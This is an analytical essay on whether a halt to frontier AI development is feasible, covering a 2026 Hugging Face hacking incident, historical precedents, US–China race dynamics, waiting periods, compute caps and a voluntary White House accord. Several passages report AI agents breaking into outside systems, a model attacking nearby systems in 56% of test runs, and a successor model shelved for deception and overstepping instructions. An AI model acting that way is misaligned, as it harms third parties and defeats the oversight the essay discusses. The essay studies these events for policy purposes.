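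Congress remained interested after the elections. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These measures are much stronger than anything on offer in Washington in July. But even the strictest of the three bills would require approval only for releasing each advanced model, which is far from a halt.

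### How much of this did the incident cause?

Some of the response was already under way. The posted draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. The bill's sponsors later cited the incident as an example of the danger. The employees' statement appeared with over 1,100 signatures only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so the organisers had probably started earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed ways to slow development in June.

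AI was also improving quickly that summer. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the incident, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its internal research. Astra had no part in the attack, so OpenAI might have slowed work on it even without the incident. Amodei said faster progress before the incident was one of his reasons for changing his mind.

OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), did not mention the incident in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that the company now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". This is weak evidence that the incident didn't matter, since a company's chief lobbyist has an obvious reason to talk about its models' capabilities instead of the hacking they did. He also called for a duty to notify organisations whose security a model has breached, which suggests that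 he was thinking about the incident.

The incident had its clearest effect inside OpenAI, which paused training and rebuilt its research systems in response. It may also have contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements after the attack, and the model failed them because of similar behaviour, though the company hasn't said whether the model would have passed the old ones. Outside OpenAI, the incident mostly strengthened existing proposals. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the jump in capabilities, because the incident was one of the ways people found out about the jump.

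### What earlier disasters achieved

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls sudden, harmful events that draw attention to a problem "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared the American response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. How much changed after an event depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers had an agenda to promote after each earthquake, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes, and hurricanes led to less change. Congress had argued over oil spill legislation for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

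International agreements are harder to get. The Option Space, a newsletter, compares several crises and finds that agreements usually followed when an institution, a solution and political support already existed.

| Event | What followed internationally | Time taken | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Test ban treaty | 10 months | Nuclear tests, except underground |
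| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews | 3 years | Nothing |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Duties to warn and help other countries | 5 months | Nothing |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years | Ozone-destroying chemicals, in stages |

The missile crisis fits the three conditions closely. It frightened both superpowers enough to make them want an agreement, and they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so much of the work was done. But they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so the 1963 treaty banned only the kinds of test they could verify and left out underground ones. Both countries then carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty also did not bind the newcomers France and China, which did not sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

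At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down but released very little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area, companies cancelled many planned reactors, and the government approved no new ones until 2012. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a halt. Existing reactors kept running, as existing models would in an AI halt. However, reactor orders had been falling since the mid-1970s because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. Americans were also not worried that other countries went on building reactors, but they would worry a great deal if Chinese companies went on building stronger AI during an American halt.

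After the Chernobyl accident spread radiation across Europe, governments agreed on two treaties within five months because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and member countries, including the Soviet Union. The treaties require countries to warn each other of accidents and offer help, but they do not restrict reactors. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has a similar purpose. However, Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, so an accident in one country can sometimes lead another to shut down its industry.

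The ozone treaty did restrict the dangerous activity itself, but by then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing the treaty. AI companies have no obvious substitute for building stronger models.

Amodei thinks a far more destructive incident could be possible within 6 to 12 months. The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl show that governments can sign an agreement in that time if most of the preparation is already done. A draft treaty for an AI halt exists, but no institution has the standing of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and much of the verification technology is missing.

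### When a disaster makes a halt less likely

Some shocks speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Congress put billions of dollars into education within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. An AI attack that crippled a country's power grid would frighten people, but it would also show generals what AI can do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore counts an event as useful only if it turns people against further development.

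Even the Hugging Face incident gave people reasons to build stronger AI. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from Ted Lieu's office, quotes one supporter of the Kill Switch Act who called the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate".

People can also blame a disaster on whoever was closest to it. Amodei warned against treating the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. METR has documented dozens of them across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a Chinese model had attacked an American company, many people in Washington would probably have taken it as a reason to race harder. The dispute over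 where COVID-19 came from similarly damaged cooperation between the two countries. World Health Organization members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States did not join it.

Finally, governments and companies may fix only what went wrong last time. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards. Astra, a later model, never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor for deception and overstepping its instructions. The fixes may well have made Astra safer, but they didn't ensure that its successor would be safe.

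### Waiting for a worse one

If the Hugging Face incident was too small to bring about a halt, a larger disaster might do it. But it would probably come later, when chips had spread further and AI research was moving faster, so it wouldn't necessarily be more likely to lead to a halt. To use invented numbers, suppose an incident today had a 10% chance of persuading governments to halt, and an 80% chance that, once persuaded, they would still have the means and the time. The overall chance of a halt would be 8%. If a much worse disaster in three years had a 60% chance of persuading them but only a 10% chance of coming early enough, the overall chance would be 6%.

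*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond, so any warning has to come from a much weaker AI. People who doubt the larger danger could then reply that the accident had nothing to do with superintelligence. This argument assumes that a system is either too weak to be convincing or too strong to stop, but there may be many systems in between. The Hugging Face agents were capable enough to alarm the head of a rival company, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

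*Will there be warning shots?* recommends acting on the warnings people already have. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds a moral objection, that hoping for a disaster means hoping for what safety advocates are trying to prevent. Two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, similarly asked governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Accepting these arguments doesn't rule out preparing for a disaster, for example by having a treaty and trained inspectors ready. But relying on a disaster is reckless, because nobody can choose how large it will be, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it.

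Leaders might also act without a disaster. *Warning shots*, a forum post, argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas advanced AI threatens them personally. It points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the governments that understood this early tried to build the bomb, and the United States proposed international control only after Hiroshima.

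## Is the race as fixed as the claim assumes?

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. By the summer of 1942, Germany had decided against a large effort. The Allies learned this in late 1944, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project, but the work continued.

The lock-in claim assumes that developers and states are racing. If they race partly because each believes the others are racing, people who call the race unstoppable may help create it.

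### Racing an opponent who is not there

The "missile gap" is the best-known case. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 missiles of its own.

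The two countries would probably have armed anyway, since they had many other reasons to. But the mistaken belief in a gap made the American build-up hard to oppose, and the build-up left Soviet leaders with a real gap to close. Correcting the mistake reversed none of this, which weakens the hope that better information would end a race in AI.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people are too quick to see AI development as a race. She writes that the idea "seems much stickier than alternatives", even when the incentives don't really create a race. She also thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. If only fear of China keeps the US government from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down, and somebody could tell Chinese officials so.

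Some of the people who talk about a race benefit from doing so. The publication Transformer traces the use of China as an argument against regulation to 2018, citing Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony after a scandal over Facebook users' data as an early example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted training material would hurt the United States in the race. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both American parties now agree that AI policy must keep China from dominating the field. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

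Companies can also speed up a race while trying to make it safer. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which its safety practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He says this works better for a company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate.

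The best reply is that a race can start from a mistaken belief and become real before anyone discovers the mistake. However this one started, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026. An American company that slowed down now would risk losing customers, even if nobody called it a race.

### What China's leaders want

China's companies could be competing hard even if their government isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China's strategy puts long-term development goals first and that the companies racing to AGI are American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the race for global dominance is largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

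Rendall and colleagues reached a more cautious version of this conclusion in October 2026. China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions.

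Some evidence suggests that China is racing for superintelligence, though none of it shows that the leadership has decided to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that in 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy the "high ground in critical and core AI technologies", but this could refer to chips and factory robots. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, but he leads a company, not the government. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 are also a step towards the kind of control that Rendall and colleagues found missing.

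Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, though. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government that wrongly believed it was in an arms race might take dangerous risks, and notes that Western observers have overestimated China's progress before. It recommends checking, for example by tracking how much electricity Chinese data centres use. Such data could reveal a large project, but little about its purpose.

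If the race is mainly between American companies, the American government could stop much of it by law without needing other countries to agree. But Chinese companies would then be months behind and free to continue, whatever their government's aims. China seems to have little interest in superintelligence. A government that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to race for it, but also little reason to admit foreign inspectors to prevent it. Anyone who persuades Beijing that superintelligence would be dangerous may also persuade it that superintelligence would be powerful. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could convince Beijing of superintelligence's power without convincing it of the danger.

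### Technologies that countries left alone

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and genetically modified food. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Useful technologies can also go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

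Human reproductive cloning fits her argument fairly well. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Negotiations on a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. Dozens of countries passed their own bans. A European protocol from 1998 also forbids cloning people in the countries that ratified it, but most of the world adopted the same rule without a treaty.

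However, governments never had much incentive to pursue human cloning. The technique was unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a country that refuses to clone people does not fall behind one that does.

Geoengineering is a harder test. Aircraft could spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, estimates in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring a large country benefits of at least tens of billions. One such country could pay for it alone and still benefit, yet none does. AI Impacts attributes this to a lack of research showing that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund.

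Geoengineering shows that states sometimes forgo a large benefit even without a binding ban. But a country that cooled the planet would also cool its rivals and so gain no lead over them, and a country that waited could still do it later. Scientists' opposition also stopped geoengineering before it had a large industry behind it, and AI already has one.

Grace thinks genetic enhancement of people would make a country more competitive, which makes it a closer parallel to AI. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. China restrained its own researchers in a field where going ahead might have brought an advantage. But that advantage would have taken decades to arrive, while a better AI model brings in money within months.

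Grace argues more broadly that people can all hold back from something without an agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone would gain by it. If AI is as dangerous as some people fear, then building it is bad for the builder too, and spreading good information might be enough to stop people from building it. This would work best if the danger were obvious before anyone built the dangerous model. At present, developers earn money from one model after another, and nobody knows which will be the first that is too dangerous to build.

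### Does waiting help?

A halt might also become easier with time. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which makes them more likely to see a moratorium as in their interest. They cite the events of 2023 and the 2024 summit in Seoul, where eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Company heads have since publicly changed their minds. Verification can also improve, as it did when satellites made the 1972 missile freeze possible.

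However, waiting does not reliably produce fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led people to treat deterrence as permanent. Roussel and colleagues also expect that restraint would be harder if more states could build superintelligence.

Whether waiting helps depends on how fast each of these things changes.

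| What changes | Speed | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to stop | Days after a shock, otherwise years | Easier or harder |
| Controls built into chips | Good versions were two to five years away in 2025 | Easier |
| Compute needed for a given ability | Falls perhaps tenfold a year | Harder |
| Progress at Anthropic | About twice as fast as before | Harder |

Training a 10^26 FLOP model today takes about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. As training becomes more efficient, a secret run could match that model with fewer chips in the same time, making it harder for inspectors to find. The drafters of the proposed treaty think inspectors could probably detect a cluster of 10,000 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. The number of chips needed would fall from 10,000 to 100 in two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, or in a little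 over four if it improved threefold a year.

Verification would therefore have to speed up the most. To keep pace with a tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency, inspectors would need to detect clusters a tenth as large each year, unless governments slowed the research that produces the gain. Governments can become willing to halt development within days of a shock, but inspection technology can't improve that quickly.

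The calculation applies only if a halt has to prevent models at today's level. If dangerous models need a hundred times more compute than today's, inspectors have two more years at the faster rate. Waiting therefore looks much better to someone who thinks dangerous models are far off.

### A pause that never ends

Some opponents of a pause worry that it would succeed and then last too long. One contributor to a 2023 forum debate on pausing estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end. A temporary pause might be extended because nobody can prove that a model is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. Chips would also accumulate, so a restart would look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted. People who wanted to protect jobs might defend the ban even after the original fear had passed.

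The contributor's main example was Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. That summer it decided to close all its reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023. But the moratorium led back to an older policy that already had strong support. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and had weakened it only months before the accident.

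Other moratoriums have ended. Biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed most of them within about two years, under safety rules. In 2017, the United States lifted a 2014 pause on funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which the contributor counted among those that became bans, ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. They signed the test ban treaty two years later.

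The same contributor thought that a long ban would need something like a world government and a police state, because training would become so cheap. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, though the temptation to defect is smaller there. Another participant replied that states would almost certainly end a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, the difficulty of enforcing a ban makes an endless one less likely.

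Keeping a ban for an extra ten years could still do harm, especially if AI would have cured diseases in that time. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether anyone had learned to build advanced AI safely. A fixed term, as in Finke's proposal, would force governments to reconsider the ban, though they could keep renewing it.

It is also hard to fear an endless ban while believing that competition makes a halt impossible. Anyone who sees a serious chance that governments will hold AI back for more than ten years must think that competition has not yet ruled out a halt.

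### Infeasible or unwanted?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland argued in the AI Futures Project's reply the next day that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek a deal with China. The two sides disagree about facts as well as values.

| Question | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| How much time does alignment need? | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Many years |
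| How long is the American lead? | Long enough for reasonable precautions | Nowhere near many years |
| How safe is safe enough? | Risks that are "very small" | High confidence before anyone builds dangerous AI |
| What if China will not stop? | The United States must stay ahead | Resume as slowly as possible without losing |

The first two rows are disagreements about facts. Neither side gives a figure for the US lead over China. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, which would not cover even one extra year unless the United States extended it. According to Mowshowitz, who accepts this part of the argument, Amodei says there are other ways to hold China back. Tighter chip controls might extend the lead enough for Amodei's plan, but hardly enough for the AI Futures Project's. The larger factual disagreement is therefore about alignment, and nobody has evidence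 that could settle it. Lifland does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work.

Amodei's estimate also makes small delays look more useful. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also held back a training run. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

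Amodei and the AI Futures Project are closer in their values about China than they sound, since both would build AI rather than let China win. They differ more over what people would lose if AI were delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. The AI Futures Project's main goal is to prevent AI that could end humanity from being built until people know how to build it safely.

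If China agreed to stop and inspectors could prove that it had, the AI Futures Project would have the deal it wants, but two of Amodei's three reasons for continuing development would remain. Evidence that a halt was possible might therefore not change his mind. He might be persuaded by evidence that alignment needs many years, because he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

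If the companies are in a stag hunt, the head of a leading company can make a pause less likely by calling it infeasible, because competitors then have less reason to hold back.

Both sides have interests in the answer. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, and Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit the company, partly because they would require rivals to do testing that Anthropic already does. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to say that careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The AI Futures Project sells no models, but it is promoting its own Plan A, and its reputation rests partly on forecasts of rapid and dangerous progress. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show that either side is wrong. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed a halt to the other,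 and this makes it harder to check the claim that a halt is infeasible.

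## Can the option to halt be kept open without halting now?

People who disagree about a pause can still agree that someone should be able to impose one. Amodei calls a pause undesirable. But in a passage that Lifland quotes, he also asks for a law that would let the government stop a company from training a frontier model internally or releasing it if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

### Building the brakes first

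Carlsmith made the general case for "building the brakes" in March 2026. Making AI safe takes an unknown amount of time, and in some realistic futures humanity survives only if it slows development. Carlsmith writes that people who reject any restraint are in effect saying of those futures that "our plan is to die".

Whether to halt depends on how fast a delay reduces the risk from AI. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of a delay would easily achieve that, though perhaps not several decades. Nobody can yet measure how fast a delay would reduce the risk, which is a reason to have the means to halt ready before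 deciding whether to use them.

Carlsmith gives two main reasons why they would be hard to build. One is that algorithmic research needs little that outsiders can see. Suppose the leading developers stop, and someone evading the halt has 10% as much compute as they do. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, in line with a 2024 estimate, the evader catches up in a little over two years, or about four and a half with 1% as much compute. Both could take longer if progress slowed during the halt. To be confident that no such project existed anywhere, governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". He concludes that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts that they could hold for decades.

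His other reason is that strong international controls can concentrate power. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could work the same way. But rival countries have no neutral body they would all trust with their algorithms. Control therefore tends to pass to one joint project, or to a country strong enough to impose its rules on the rest, and either could abuse it. Carlsmith points out that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, and suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving the rules an expiry date. The domestic measures proposed in 2026 carry less of this danger, because they leave several companies in control of their own models.

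### Outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee, judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them. They preserve knowledge, such as METR's findings on automated research at Anthropic, that a government would need to decide when to stop. Evaluators could also confirm that a company had slowed down, which its rivals would want to know before slowing down themselves.

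Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But they can only report their findings, and the company may redact them, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. The blocking power in Amodei's proposed law would let a government act on the evaluators' reports. Lifland supports that power but expects constant disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is immature. If the American government used it against every frontier developer at once, it would achieve the domestic part of a halt.

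### The White House accord

For now the companies have made only a voluntary promise, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
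2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Gan quotes them as saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

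Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Its third layer does resemble them, but Mascellino doesn't mention auditors getting employee-like access, and they report to the company's own board. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It may train auditors who would be needed during a halt, but a government could still learn too late that it should call for a halt.

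The accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model companies respond to extra safety work by racing faster. If the audits made safety research 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Writing the four layers into law would leave this incentive in place. Gan's model does not cover how well the audits themselves work, so it omits benefits such as an auditor catching a dangerous AI system before it escapes.

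### Waiting periods

Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could substantially extend the 60 to 90 days that a company must wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates how much this wait and Anthropic's 14-day version would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
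| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The estimates for the longer period assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. The estimates for the 14-day period assume it stays in force throughout the acceleration of AI research, which Anthropic has not promised. All four estimates are medians of wide ranges. Even the 14-day period would postpone dangerous capabilities by more than Anthropic's six-week delay to a single training run, which postpones them by two or three days in Lifland's model.

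A waiting period delays automated research by only about its own length, probably because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. A two-month wait would be too short to negotiate a halt, since governments took more than twice as long to agree on the treaties after Chernobyl. The wait could be more useful for letting evaluators test a model before it speeds up any research. If they found something alarming, the agency could extend the wait without a new law from Congress. An indefinite extension would keep the newest models from building their successors, though companies could continue their research with older models and human researchers.

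### Limits on compute

Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. The alternative is to block models that reach certain capabilities until their safety improves, but regulators would then have to judge how dangerous each model is. With a cap, they would only have to measure how chips are used, though a company could try to disguise research as work for customers.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a cap could lengthen the 18 months racing companies take to go from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan reports the first two figures below, and the other two follow from the same equations.

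| Compute for capability research | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| 50% of a growing total | 18 months |
| 25% of a growing total | 22 months |
| 5% of a growing total | 33 months |
| Fixed at its starting amount | 32 months |

Halving the compute used for research gains only four months because research has diminishing returns and total compute doubles every six months. A cap on research's share of compute therefore becomes less effective as companies add chips. Capping the amount of research compute works about as well as cutting its share by 90%.

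Limits on new hardware would stop the total stock of chips from growing. If companies kept half of that stock on research, the period would again last 32 months. But they could move chips from customers to research, and with 95% of the stock on research they would finish in 23 months. Hardware limits would therefore work better combined with a cap on research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hardware. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Both models assume that finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. If AI could find them mostly by reasoning instead of running experiments, limits on compute would gain less time.

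A cap on research leaves the chips in place, so a company could use them for research again as soon as the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up with where they would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. Hardware limits make catching up harder because developers can't use chips that were never made. They would also keep the response window from shrinking. Of these measures, hardware limits would do the most to keep the option to halt open, but chipmakers would lose sales from the first day.

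Chip tracking preserves the ability to find the people a halt would have to bind, without slowing anyone down now. In Carlsmith's example, reducing the evader's share of compute from 10% to 1% gains more than two years, so better records would let a halt last longer. He mentions proposals for chips that reveal their location or connect only to approved chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three chip bills in Congress, including the Chip Security bill, which as introduced in 2025 would have required a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Tracking is easiest to begin early, since investigators have to trace older chips through sales records.

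### Does slowing down at home waste a lead?

Waiting periods and research caps would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. One objection is that the United States needs its lead to bargain with China, and would be giving it up before the talks began.

Gan's model of rival countries partly supports the objection. A leader that slows down can stay ahead but with a smaller lead, which leaves its rival less to make up later. If the rival keeps racing, a waiting period lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI but raises the risk for the world. It slows the leader mainly towards the end, when models are very capable and the rival can catch up. The risk for the world may rise partly because Gan assumes the rival learns only half as much from its safety research as the leader does. If Chinese developers were as careful as American ones, letting them catch up would be less dangerous.

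The measures that companies have proposed would use up little of the lead over Chinese developers. That lead averages seven months, so a two-month delay would use up less than a third of it and a two-week delay about a fifteenth, even if the followers did not slow down at all. A lead also makes people safer only if the leader uses it up at some point, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

Lifland replies that a pause would show China that the United States was serious. That would matter if the two countries are in a stag hunt, as Carlsmith thinks they could be. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore cuts the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is going to rush, but raises it by 40 if the rival is going to hold back.

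However, restraint is convincing only if the country showing it gives something up. A 14-day wait leaves the American lead almost intact, so Beijing would learn very little from it. Beijing would learn much more from a full pause, but the lead would shrink much faster. Washington could protect its lead by tightening chip controls at the same time, and in Gan's model, holding back the rival's research gives the leader more time. But Chinese officials might then see the pause as part of a plan to keep China behind.

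Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an American pause. If China needed 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, as the follower does in Gan's example, the United States could pause for three months to find out and still be ahead. If China could catch up faster, there would be less time to pause. Chinese officials would also need some way to verify that American companies had stopped. Without evaluators they trusted or reliable records of the chips, they might suspect that the work was continuing in secret.
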